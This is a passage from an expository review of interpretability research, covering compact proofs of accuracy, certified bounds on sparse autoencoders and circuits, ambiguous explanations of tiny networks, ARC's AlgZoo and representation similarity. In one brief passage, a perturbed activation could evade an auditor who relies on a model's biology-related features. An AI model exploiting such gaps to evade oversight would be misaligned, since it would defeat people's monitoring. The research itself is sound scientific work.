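Even without a general theory of training, researchers can prove properties of a particular trained network whose weights they know. Such a proof can succeed even if nobody understands the network, so it matters what each proof guarantees.

### Compact proofs

Trying every possible input is the surest way to measure a network's accuracy, and it requires no understanding of how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether a good explanation of a network could shorten this process. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP block, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The roughly 16.8 million possible inputs are few enough to test them all, and the transformers' average accuracy is 99.92%.

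Their explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. Given 12, 40, 41 and 7, the head puts about 77% of its attention on 41 and nearly all the rest on 40.

To turn this into a proof, Gross and colleagues write a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from the network's weights, and they prove that the true accuracy is never lower. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic steps the program takes. Where the explanation leaves out part of the network, the program assumes that part takes the values that would lower accuracy the most. A more faithful explanation reduces the effect of these worst-case assumptions, so the guaranteed accuracy is closer to the true accuracy.

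One intermediate proof relies on attention computing a weighted average. In these transformers, if the answer is right for certain simpler sequences, it is also right for a mixture of them. For the sequence 5, 9, 40, 12, it is enough to check sequences that keep the 40 and the final 12 and use at most one other number, 5 or 9.

| Proof | Arithmetic steps (roughly) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
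| Try every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder estimates of the leftovers | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, but the guarantee drops because the shorter proofs depend more on an explanation that isn't quite right. Among proofs of similar length, networks whose attention fitted the explanation more closely had tighter guarantees, although the correlation was moderate.

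Gross and colleagues conclude that shorter proofs seem to both require and provide more understanding. This is plausible for the 102 proof strategies they tried, because they built those strategies from an explanation that people had already found. But the program would work just as well with a pattern that no person could understand, so it guarantees the network's accuracy without guaranteeing that anyone understands the network.

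### Why small errors add up

In the attention calculation, the pattern "larger numbers get more attention" is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern, so ignoring the other patterns changes very little. The network produces this pattern by multiplying several matrices, and an even shorter proof would simplify each matrix separately. But that proof would have to assume that the errors from these simplifications combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues found that this makes the bound on the total error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the accuracy guarantee becomes worthless.

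As a simple example, 100 errors of 0.1 with random signs usually add up to about 1 in either direction, but in the worst case, when they all have the same sign, they add up to 10. If the right answer leads by 5, the network will almost always be right, but a proof based only on the size of the errors can't rule out a wrong answer.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up across layers. If so, compact proofs about deep networks are limited by something more basic than computing time. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens, which would be a weaker guarantee.

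### What followed

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the method to an MLP block. Their transformers add numbers on a clock face with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had described what goes into and out of the block but had found out what it does only by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that its neurons approximate the area under a curve, with each neuron supplying one thin rectangle. For inputs a and b, a candidate answer c and a frequency k, the exact area is

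⅔ · cos(k(a + b − c))

which is largest when c is the right answer. The error depends on how evenly the rectangles cover the curve, so a program can bound it from the weights without running all 3,481 pairs of inputs. They count a bound as meaningful if the error is smaller than the quantity being approximated, which is a modest standard.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had explained such networks differently. Wu and colleagues built an idealised network that follows an explanation exactly, then bounded how far the real network can differ from it. If the right answer scores 5 points higher than any other in the idealised network, and the differences can reduce that lead by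 at most 3, the real network must also choose the right answer.

They trained 100 of these networks. One of the earlier explanations, in which each neuron treats certain groups of rearrangements alike, gave a guaranteed accuracy of 0% for every network. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half. Computing the guarantee took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every input. When they inspected the networks with no guarantee, they found that many did not fit the explanation, which they hadn't known before the proof failed.

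Wu and colleagues warn that a failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation. Someone has to translate the informal explanation into a program, and a wasteful translation can make a partly correct explanation score 0%. A successful proof is much better evidence. Here, a false explanation seems able to pass an intervention test. The earlier team had tested its explanation by intervening on a network, and Wu and colleagues got similar results from a network for which that explanation can't be true.

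*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation, regardless of how researchers found it. So far, researchers have mostly used these proofs on networks small enough to check by trying every input.

### Bounding the gap between a model and its replacement

Ladner and Althoff bound the mismatch between a language model and the sparse autoencoders or transcoders that stand in for parts of it, over a whole set of activations. They call such a replacement δ-equivalent to the original at a given layer if, for every activation in the set,

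largest entry of |original output − replacement output| ≤ δ

The original output is the MLP block's output for a transcoder and the activation itself for an autoencoder. If a block produces (3.0, 1.0) and the transcoder produces (2.6, 1.3), the entries differ by 0.4 and 0.3, so δ must be at least 0.4. Ladner and Althoff call the replacement faithful if δ is "sufficiently small", but don't give a number.

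To build the set, they take a sentence containing a word with many meanings and paraphrase the text before that word. They record the layer's activation at the word for each version and take the smallest box that contains all these activations. If one entry ranges from −1 to 1 across the paraphrases, the box includes every value in between. The box therefore contains infinitely many activations, so they can't all be tested one by one.

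Reachability analysis sends the whole box through the network at once. The program stores a set of activations as a zonotope, which is a centre plus a list of shifts:

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + …

where each β can be anything from −1 to 1. Multiplying by weights and adding biases turns one zonotope into another exactly. A ReLU bends the set, so the program encloses the result in a slightly larger set instead. For h between −1 and 1, it can use

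ReLU(h) = 0.5h + e, where e is between 0 and 0.5

Suppose a block outputs h, and its transcoder outputs ReLU(h) − ReLU(−h), which always equals h. The enclosure for the transcoder is (0.5h + e₁) − (−0.5h + e₂), or h + e₁ − e₂. Subtracting the block's output leaves e₁ − e₂, which is between −0.5 and 0.5. The program therefore certifies δ = 0.5, although the true mismatch is zero. The certified value is a safe upper bound, but it can be loose. If the program bounded the two outputs separately, ignoring that both depend on the same h, the bound would be 2.5. Ladner and Althoff therefore analyse the original and the replacement as a single network that computes their difference.

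They also search each box for an activation with a large mismatch, which gives a lower bound on δ. The smallest δ that holds lies between this bound and the certified one. For the first layer of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, they certified the autoencoder for a δ below 1. The certified δ is larger in later layers. The lower bound grows too, so loose enclosures can't be the only cause of the increase.

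### Changing one word

Ladner and Althoff then checked whether the same features stay active when the wording changes. They compared the 20 most active features before and after the change, and divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one list. If the lists share ten features, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. They tested five families of small open models at several levels of paraphrase, from swapping in one synonym to having a language model reword the whole text.

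| Model and replacement | One synonym, worst layer | One synonym, average over layers | Full rewording, worst layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B, autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
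| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An overlap of 0.27 means only eight or nine of the 20 features remain. These are the worst cases the search found, so the true worst cases may be even lower.

However, the search covers every activation in the box, and the activation it finds may not correspond to any real sentence. In one example, the sentence is a question about how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment, and an allowed paraphrase changes "someone" to "somebody". Four of the eight most active features at "culture" had labels related to biology, such as mold growth. The search found a point in the box where none of those four was still in the top eight. Some nearby activation could therefore fool an auditor who relies on those features, but changing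 "someone" to "somebody" may not be enough to do so.

Low overlap between features may also be partly due to the language model. GPT-2 changes its next-token prediction on 21% of the paraphrases with one synonym, and if the original computation changes, a faithful replacement should show different features.

Ladner and Althoff retrained the replacement, the autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2, with an added penalty for the size of the set of possible differences. The certified mismatch δ fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features on unchanged text fell from 74 to 14. But the median δ was still about 50, for boxes with a median radius of only 0.69. When they gave every sentence a box of the same size, δ fell by only about 40% to 70%. For the smallest boxes, with a radius of 0.01, retraining almost tripled the certified δ.

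Retraining did little to guarantee that the same features stay active. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others could exceed its lowest possible value anywhere in the box. Only two or three of the original 20 passed this test.

Each of these certificates covers only one layer, with a box built from recorded activations. Certifying a whole model would require following the paraphrases through every layer, but the enclosures become too loose long before the last one. Ladner and Althoff propose verifying each block separately and showing that all its possible outputs fit inside the next block's box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are currently about five times too small for this.

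Even a complete chain of certificates would guarantee only numerical agreement. The certificates could hold even if a feature had the wrong label, since δ does not depend on the labels. Ladner and Althoff add that a faithful replacement can have too few features to represent something unsafe that the original model encodes.

### Two ways to certify a circuit

Two papers from 2026 prove guarantees about circuits, but they guard against different failures. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* addresses circuits that match the network on the inputs researchers tried but fail on slightly different ones. A verifier compares the full network and the circuit on the same input, and tries to prove that their outputs differ by at most δ for every input in a small region. When the circuit runs, the rest of the network is fixed at chosen values, such as zero. A second kind of certificate fixes the input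 instead, and lets the parts outside the circuit take any values that some input in a region would give them.

The tests used small image classifiers. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, only 46.5% of circuits found by ordinary sampling agreed with the network across the whole region. For TaxiNet, an image set used in verification research, the figure was 9.5%. All the certified circuits agreed, as the proof requires, and they were only slightly larger. But each took about 50 minutes to find for CIFAR-10, compared with a quarter of a second by sampling.

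The paper also distinguishes several meanings of a "minimal" circuit, using a network that combines six parts by XOR. One part outputs x₂, two output x₁, two output "x₁ XOR x₂" and the last always outputs 0, so the network always outputs x₂. A circuit made of the x₂ part and both x₁ parts gives the right answer. Removing any one part breaks it, but removing both x₁ parts together does no harm, because they cancel. Another faithful circuit uses one x₁ part and one "x₁ XOR x₂" part, and neither can be removed, alone or together. So more than one explanation can agree exactly with the network on every input and have no removable parts. Under certain conditions on the regions, adding parts never breaks a certified circuit. Deleting parts one by one then produces a circuit from which no group of parts can be removed, but other such circuits may still exist.

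In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) address a different problem, that the circuit for "crocodile" may change when someone replaces a few of the crocodile photographs used to find it. They run an existing circuit-finding method 1,000 times, each time on a random selection of the photographs, and keep the parts that it nearly always selects. In the standard setting for images, each photograph has a 60% chance of being left out of a run, and a part must be selected in more than 95% of the runs.

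If someone replaces one photograph, 60% of the random selections leave it out, so the replacement can change at most 40% of the votes. A part with more than 95% of the votes therefore keeps more than 55%, which is still a majority. Replacing two photographs could change 64% of the votes, so the guarantee at this setting covers only one edit. Larger sets of examples allow guarantees for up to 59 edits. Because the votes come from random samples, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty.

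| | *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* | Anani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | The network and the circuit being certified | The network and the method for finding circuits |
| May vary | The input, or the values outside the circuit, within a region | A limited number of the examples used to find the circuit |
| Guaranteed | The circuit's output stays close to the network's | The choice of parts stays the same |
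| Networks tested | Small image classifiers | Larger image models (ResNet-101, ViT-B/16) and GPT-2 Small |

The method of Anani and colleagues works on larger networks because it doesn't have to analyse the network's arithmetic. For the same reason, its guarantee is weaker evidence of faithfulness. A method could be perfectly stable without explaining anything, for example by always selecting the same ten neurons whatever the examples.

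Experiments by Anani and colleagues suggest that stability helps in practice. The circuit for "digital watch" kept neurons that respond to watch faces and dropped ones that respond to wrists. But on a set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time and the full ResNet-101 only 7%, so the circuits aren't reproducing what the network does. Each circuit was also tested only on photographs of its own class, so one that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. Anani and colleagues warn against treating certified circuits as complete accounts of a model's behaviour.

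Neither certificate requires that a person can interpret the parts. A certified circuit may consist of twenty polysemantic neurons that nobody can describe.

### A proposal to bound what an explanation leaves out

Compact proofs fail when many small errors might add up, so it would help to know in advance that the details an explanation omits can't matter much. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a research programme to look for a property that would ensure this. The programme borrows from renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to describe a system at successively coarser scales. At each step they average over the finest details and adjust the remaining quantities so that the large-scale predictions stay correct.

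For a neural network, the coarse description would be a reduced set of features. Sparse autoencoders illustrate what changing the scale could mean. A small one may have a single feature for "scientist", which a larger one splits into features for Einstein, Turing and others. Greenspan and colleagues want a guarantee that, roughly, if the coarse features are held fixed, no change to the discarded details can alter a chosen behaviour by more than ε. Suppose the output is three times one coarse feature plus 0.001 times the sum of 100 fine details, each between −1 and 1. The details can then add or subtract at most 0.1, when all of them are 1 or all are −1.

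If a real model had this property, researchers could rule out dangerous behaviour in the details they had ignored. But nobody has shown that large networks have it. Many physical systems don't, and Greenspan and colleagues see no fundamental reason why networks must share the structure that makes renormalisation so powerful in physics. They expect the first rigorous versions to come in toy models and under restricted conditions, and would also accept a weaker, probabilistic bound.

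The bound on ε would be numerical, like those in the other guarantees. Whether people could understand the network would depend on the remaining coarse features, and Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge that there may still be a great many.

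## Experiments on small networks that can be checked completely

In a network with only a few dozen weights, researchers can list every candidate explanation of a given kind and test each one. This lets them study understanding more directly than proofs about accuracy do. In some slightly larger networks, they can't list every candidate, but they know the mathematics of the task completely. If explanations are ambiguous or missing even in these small networks, a shortage of data can't be the reason.

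### Every explanation of an XOR network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on XOR with inputs of 0 and 1. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and a single output. They searched it using the two methods researchers use on large models.

One way to explain a network is to find a circuit and then interpret it. The researchers ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 circuits always gave the right answer. They then tried to describe each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. They chose a cut-off, treated activations above it as "true" and the rest as "false", and checked that a logic gate could produce these values from those of the gates before it. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

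The other way is to choose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. For XOR, the algorithm might be "at least one input is 1, but not both". The researchers looked for neurons that carry the algorithm's intermediate steps. They tested each match by swapping activations between runs, as in causal abstraction, and accepted only perfect scores. They tried only two algorithms on this network. Both passed, and they found 159 perfect ways to match the algorithms' steps to neurons.

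Many of the explanations counted in these totals are closely related. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one circuit from a similar network. In some, a certain neuron means "the inputs aren't both 1", with a cut-off of −0.003, and in others it means "neither input is 1", with a cut-off of 0.321. Both fit because the activation is highest when neither input is 1, lower when one is, and lowest when both are. A person would probably say that the neuron tracks how few of the inputs are 1, but the search allowed only two values per neuron. Other interpretations differ only in the label of a gate that the final formula doesn't use.

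The same goes for algorithms. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four passed the swap test on that network. One amounts to "at least one, but not both" and another to "not (both or neither)", which is the same idea with some trues and falses exchanged. The other two add a redundant check. Learning any one of the four would give someone about the same understanding of the network. The ambiguity about location is more substantial, because either of two neurons can represent "at least one input is 1".

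The researchers repeated the count under different conditions:

| Change | Circuit first: interpretations | Algorithm first: matches |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers grow from 2 to 5 neurons | Median rises from 38 to 910,000 | Median rises from 8 to 3,700 |
| The network learns up to four tasks at once | Fewer | Fewer |
| Noise in the training inputs | Average rises from 107,000 to 285,000 | No clear change |
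| Some inputs much more common in training | More | No clear change |
| Training to a much lower loss | No clear change | Slightly fewer algorithms |

In the tests of network size, less than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one either.

### Two explanations of shuffling

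The dispute over networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one shows how this kind of ambiguity affects researchers. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 pairs of rearrangements. Mathematicians call the 120 rearrangements, together with the rule for combining them, a group.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explained the networks with group representations. A group representation assigns each shuffle a matrix so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining shuffles, and is different from a network's representation of an input. The simplest useful one assigns +1 to a shuffle made of an even number of swaps and −1 to a shuffle made of an odd number. Combining two odd shuffles gives an even one, just as (−1)(−1) = +1. This representation can't distinguish the 60 even shuffles from each other, but one that uses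 4 × 4 matrices can.

On this account, the network turns shuffles a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and gives each candidate answer c the score

score(c) = trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹

where the trace is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. If c is right, the three matrices cancel to leave the identity matrix, whose trace of 4 is the highest possible score.

Chughtai and colleagues had good evidence for this. The +1/−1 version and one 4 × 4 version together accounted for 84.8% of the variation in a network's output scores. Deleting the rest did no harm, but deleting the directions in the hidden layer that encode the 4 × 4 product made the network useless. However, networks trained from 50 random starts learned different representations and different numbers of them. The researchers concluded that one family of methods covers all the networks, but that you can't tell which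 of these methods one network has learned by interpreting another.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up but reached a different conclusion. They noticed that most neurons respond the same way to every shuffle within certain sets, called cosets. One coset contains all 24 shuffles that put card 5 in slot 1.

Their example neuron helps test whether card 5 ends up in slot 1. It uses the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for slots 1 to 5. Suppose the first shuffle moves card 5 to slot 2, which contributes −2. If the second shuffle fills slot 1 from slot 2, that contributes +2. The total is 0, and card 5 does end up in slot 1. If the second shuffle fills slot 1 from slot 1 instead, that contributes +4. The total is 2, so the neuron is active and card 5 must be somewhere else.

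If the second shuffle fills slot 1 from slot 4, the total is −4, which the ReLU turns into 0, the same activation as for a match. The network needs another neuron with all the signs reversed to detect this case. Stander and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would work better if they replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, which keeps −4 distinct from 0. When they did, the average loss over 128 networks fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth. They found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, apart from the +1/−1 version, and argued that most of the earlier evidence fits cosets equally well.

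Wu and colleagues found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly, and every network Wu's team examined had both properties. But Chughtai and colleagues had treated the multiplication step as a black box, and Stander and colleagues had left open many choices of weights, some of which would give wrong answers. Neither account was complete enough to yield a useful compact proof.

In their own account of the main case, the network uses five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and each shuffle moves these points onto one another. Each ordered pair of points has its own neuron, which takes 5 × 5 = 25 neurons. The neuron count explains why networks learn one 4 × 4 representation more often than another of the same size, a question Chughtai and colleagues had left open. The less common one needs at least ten points and therefore at least 100 neurons.

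The dispute ended in a better explanation, which is encouraging. But even after three teams worked on a network with one hidden layer and a fully understood task, Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their 100 networks. In some of the others, the neurons don't share the common direction that the explanation requires, or some of the pairs are missing.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves a result about what training produces on tasks like those in these experiments. "Spectral" here refers to a generalisation of sine and cosine waves. The network in the analysis is trained on every pair and learns the directions of its weights before their sizes, neither of which happens in ordinary training.

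### The clock and the pizza

Adding hours on a clock face is an even simpler group task, and researchers have disagreed about how networks do it too. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on a 59-hour clock, some with ordinary attention and others with attention weights fixed at a constant. They concluded that both kinds place the hours around circles but combine them differently.

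In the "clock" method, the network adds the two angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 and 5 are at 270 and 150 degrees, which add up to 420, or 60 after a full turn, so the answer is 2. In the "pizza" method, the network takes the midpoint between the two hours. All pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on the line through 1 o'clock and 7 o'clock, so the line gives the answer. With w as the angle between neighbouring hours, the scores for a candidate answer c are

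- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is 1 for 7 + 7, 0.5 for 9 + 5 and 0 for 3 + 9. The method fails for opposite hours such as 3 and 9 because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross. The networks compensate by using several circles with the hours in different orders. In the example with constant attention, accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

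The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in that network's scores on each main circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula. In the network with ordinary attention, the score of the right answer didn't depend on a − b in the same way.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded two of these trained networks and argued that they use the same algorithm. Earlier research had found that a typical neuron in the first layer receives cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ′), where θ_a and θ_b are the angles of the two hours. If φ and φ′ are equal, this can be rewritten as

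cos φ · (cos θ_a + cos θ_b) − sin φ · (sin θ_a + sin θ_b)

Every neuron for that circle then depends on the same two sums, which are twice the coordinates of the pizza midpoint. In both networks, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation within such a cluster, and the points formed a flat disc. So the supposed clock network also computed the pizza midpoint. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

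*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a more abstract description of what the networks share, which is an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets people identify a number from its remainders. For example, 7 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 1 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4. Because 59 is prime, it has no exact smaller cycles like the 3 and 4 in 12, but the network can use approximate ones. One group of neurons has a cycle of about 3.93 hours, so a neuron that responds strongly to an hour also responds to hours four places away.

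This is good evidence that the two networks are more alike than they seemed. The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the outputs remain, because the newer comparison of discs concerns the first layer of neurons. Whether two networks use "the same algorithm" therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is.

### One picture, two kinds of network

The two skull networks are a stricter comparison than the sum and difference networks for XOR, because they produce the same picture but differ sharply inside. Kumar and colleagues generalise from them to the "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis that training towards a specific objective tends to produce the disorder found in the conventional skull network, though two networks are weak evidence for such a general claim.

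If this is right, a network can perform better without being better organised internally. Ablation would also be harder to interpret, because removing one of several fragments might change nothing, while removing a part that mixes several functions might damage behaviour unrelated to the behaviour being studied.

### Unexplained at 432 weights

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, as test cases. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters (here, weights). At the time, the largest network that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters.

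ARC has spent the most time on models that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These models take in one number at a time and update a few hidden neurons.

| Weights | Hidden neurons | Length of sequence | Accuracy | Explained by ARC? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | About 99.99% | Yes |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

By ARC's unusually strict standard, an explanation should let someone work out the model's accuracy from its structure, without running it on examples. For the smallest model, ARC divided the possible inputs into regions where the model is a simple linear formula. In most regions, the signs and sizes of the weights guarantee the right answer. In two regions, the model compares the inputs using weights that match to about one part in 2,048, which gives a predicted error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close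 to the measured rate.

ARC also counts how many surprising facts about the weights an explanation has to assume. In the smallest model, checking signs and sizes accounts for 14 bits, comparing the formulas in four regions accounts for 4, and the near-perfect match in the other two regions accounts for about 22, for a total of 40. ARC counts an explanation as full understanding if this total is no larger than the amount of selection that training did. A list of every region would fail this test in a deeper model, because the number of regions grows exponentially.

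The 432-weight model can be partly understood. One neuron holds roughly the largest number before the latest one, or 0 if all the earlier numbers are negative. Another holds how much the latest number raised the maximum. After the model reads 3 and then 9, these neurons hold roughly 3 and 6. Other neurons help compute the maximum with one position left out. In the sequence 3, 9, 7, leaving out the 9 lowers the maximum to 7, the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build a model by hand with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy.

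But ARC had simple descriptions for only five of the trained model's 16 neurons. Most of the others have dense connections, and small errors in the descriptions add up. Many researchers would count the five neurons as a success, so this is a failure partly because ARC's standard is high. ARC would settle for an estimate of a model's accuracy as good as random sampling gives with the same amount of computing. It would consider even that a major breakthrough for most of the larger models in the collection.

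### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can also find an explanation where there is nothing to explain. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis, they found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because they had tested so many places that some were bound to match by chance.

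*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gathers similar results from neural networks with random weights. In its own example, a randomly initialised copy of the language model BERT processed 300 sentences from film reviews. A probe could tell positive from negative reviews to some extent, although the model had learned nothing about films or English. This is possible because random weights scramble the input without erasing it, so a word like "awful" still affects the activations.

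Other methods have the same problem. Pictures that highlight the pixels behind a network's decision can still look plausible after researchers randomise the network's weights. Sparse autoencoders find features that look interpretable in random transformers. Méloux and colleagues found several explanations for random networks that happened to compute a logic gate. Sutter and colleagues fitted algorithms to language models that couldn't do the task the algorithms solve.

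The obvious remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network. As with random labels, the comparison matters more than the raw score. If a probe gets 80% on the trained network and 78% on the random ones, its score shows little about what the network learned. If the trained network scores higher than all of 20 random copies, the result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, since 1/21 is about 4.8%. These controls don't require retraining when the method is applied after training, and some take no more compute than one run of the model.

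The paper calls this a low bar. The coset account would probably have met it, since random networks are not expected to treat whole cosets alike, but it was still incomplete. The broader proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, like the result of an opinion poll. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure error. They would then report how well the best explanation does and how much it changes with the data or the random start. If several explanations tie, they would report all of them, such as all 85 circuits for the XOR network.

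Researchers can break a tie between explanations in two main ways. If the evidence is too thin, they can allow fewer kinds of explanation. If the network has several mechanisms that are each sufficient, they need more targeted interventions. When some explanation answers every question exactly, asking fewer questions never helps, because dropping a question cannot rule out any of the tied explanations and may add more.

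The paper accepts a preference for simple explanations but gives an example in which the two simplest are mirror images. It also acknowledges that researchers could choose rules that favour the explanation they prefer. The proposal only requires them to disclose their choice, which falls short of a guarantee but would let readers distinguish findings from assumptions.

### From dozens of weights to billions

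The XOR network disproves the claim that the usual tests of a circuit always leave a single explanation, but it doesn't show that large models are equally ambiguous. In the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, the number of explanations rose with extra neurons and fell with extra tasks. Language models have vastly more of both, so the counts can't simply be extended to them.

The researchers also tried a larger network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. It has 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three neurons each. They found 3,209 valid circuits in those last three layers alone, and the whole network has at least that many if the earlier layers contain any valid circuit. But the researchers could count them only because they had made the last layers tiny, so this is still mostly a result about a small network.

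Successes are even harder to extend to large networks. Stander and colleagues point out that they could test every possible input, had a small model, and could draw on a well-studied branch of mathematics. Nobody has a comparable theory of what makes a good answer to a medical question. But some parts of a language model, such as a feature for French text, may be easier to describe than a shuffling network because describing them doesn't require group theory.

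ARC argues that small networks are relevant to large ones because language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo. A complete explanation of a language model would have to cover how it finds the second-largest number in a list, which is difficult to explain even in a network that does nothing else. This is a strong argument against expecting a complete explanation soon, but a much weaker one against narrower aims, such as detecting when a model is about to lie.

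## Measured similarity between networks, and between networks and people

Researchers can measure how similar two networks are internally without explaining either one, and they can check whether a network groups things as people do. Both are possible for large networks, even though nobody can list every explanation of a large network the way researchers did for XOR. If networks and people turned out to share most of their concepts, interpretability researchers would already have words for much of what they find.

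### Why networks might converge

The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives one reason to expect shared concepts. Most details of a physical system make no difference to anything far away. For example, an engineer in the next room can predict almost everything she needs to know about a tank of gas from its temperature, pressure and volume, without tracking its enormous number of molecules. Wentworth hypothesizes that most systems have a short summary like this, and that everyday concepts such as "tree" are roughly such summaries. If he is right, many different kinds of mind should arrive at the same concepts, because the summaries depend on the world and not on who is studying it.

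This claim is about which concepts a network learns, not how it encodes them. For example, a network could track the temperature of a gas in a pattern of activations that nobody recognises.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a similar claim about networks in particular. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of the same event, so a model that gets good at predicting either one has to learn something about the event itself.

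One of their arguments is that each extra task rules out some representations. Suppose 1,000 representations would do for one task, and each further task rules out nine in ten of those left. Only one remains after four tasks. Another argument is that a small network may be unable to form the best representation, so different small networks form different substitutes, while large networks can all reach the best one. This assumes that a single best representation exists. The sum and difference networks for XOR show that a task can have two equally good solutions. But XOR is only one tiny task, and Méloux and colleagues did find fewer explanations when a network learned several tasks at once. The third argument is that deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and larger ones do so more strongly, which also leaves fewer possible representations.

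To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the models that did well on more tasks arranged photographs more similarly to one another. They then compared vision models with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the images.

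Huh and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the senses may limit the convergence, since touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the supposed endpoint is a probability distribution over events in the world, not a representation. Huh and colleagues don't say what form a network's knowledge of that distribution would take.

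### Two ways to score similarity

Two networks usually have different numbers of neurons, so researchers can't compare them neuron by neuron. Instead, they run both networks on the same inputs and compare which inputs each network represents as similar.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, starts with a table for each network that has an entry for every pair of inputs. The entry for inputs i and j is K_ij = h_i·h_j, where h_i is the network's activation for input i minus its average activation. If K and L are the tables of the two networks, then

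CKA = (sum of K_ij·L_ij) / √((sum of K_ij²) × (sum of L_ij²))

where each sum runs over the whole table. The score is 1 if the tables are the same apart from their scale, and 0 if they have nothing in common. Rotating all of a network's activations, or enlarging them all equally, doesn't change the score, but stretching them in one direction does.

Neighbour overlap, the score that Huh and colleagues used, ignores distances and considers only which inputs are closest to each other. For each input, researchers list the k nearest inputs in each network and count how many are on both lists:

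overlap = average over all inputs of (number of shared neighbours / k)

For example, suppose a vision model and a language model each place five things along a line, and k is 2.

| Item | Position in vision model | Position in language model | Nearest two, vision | Nearest two, language | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 0 | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 |
| Wolf | 1 | 3 | dog, cat | cat, dog | 2 |
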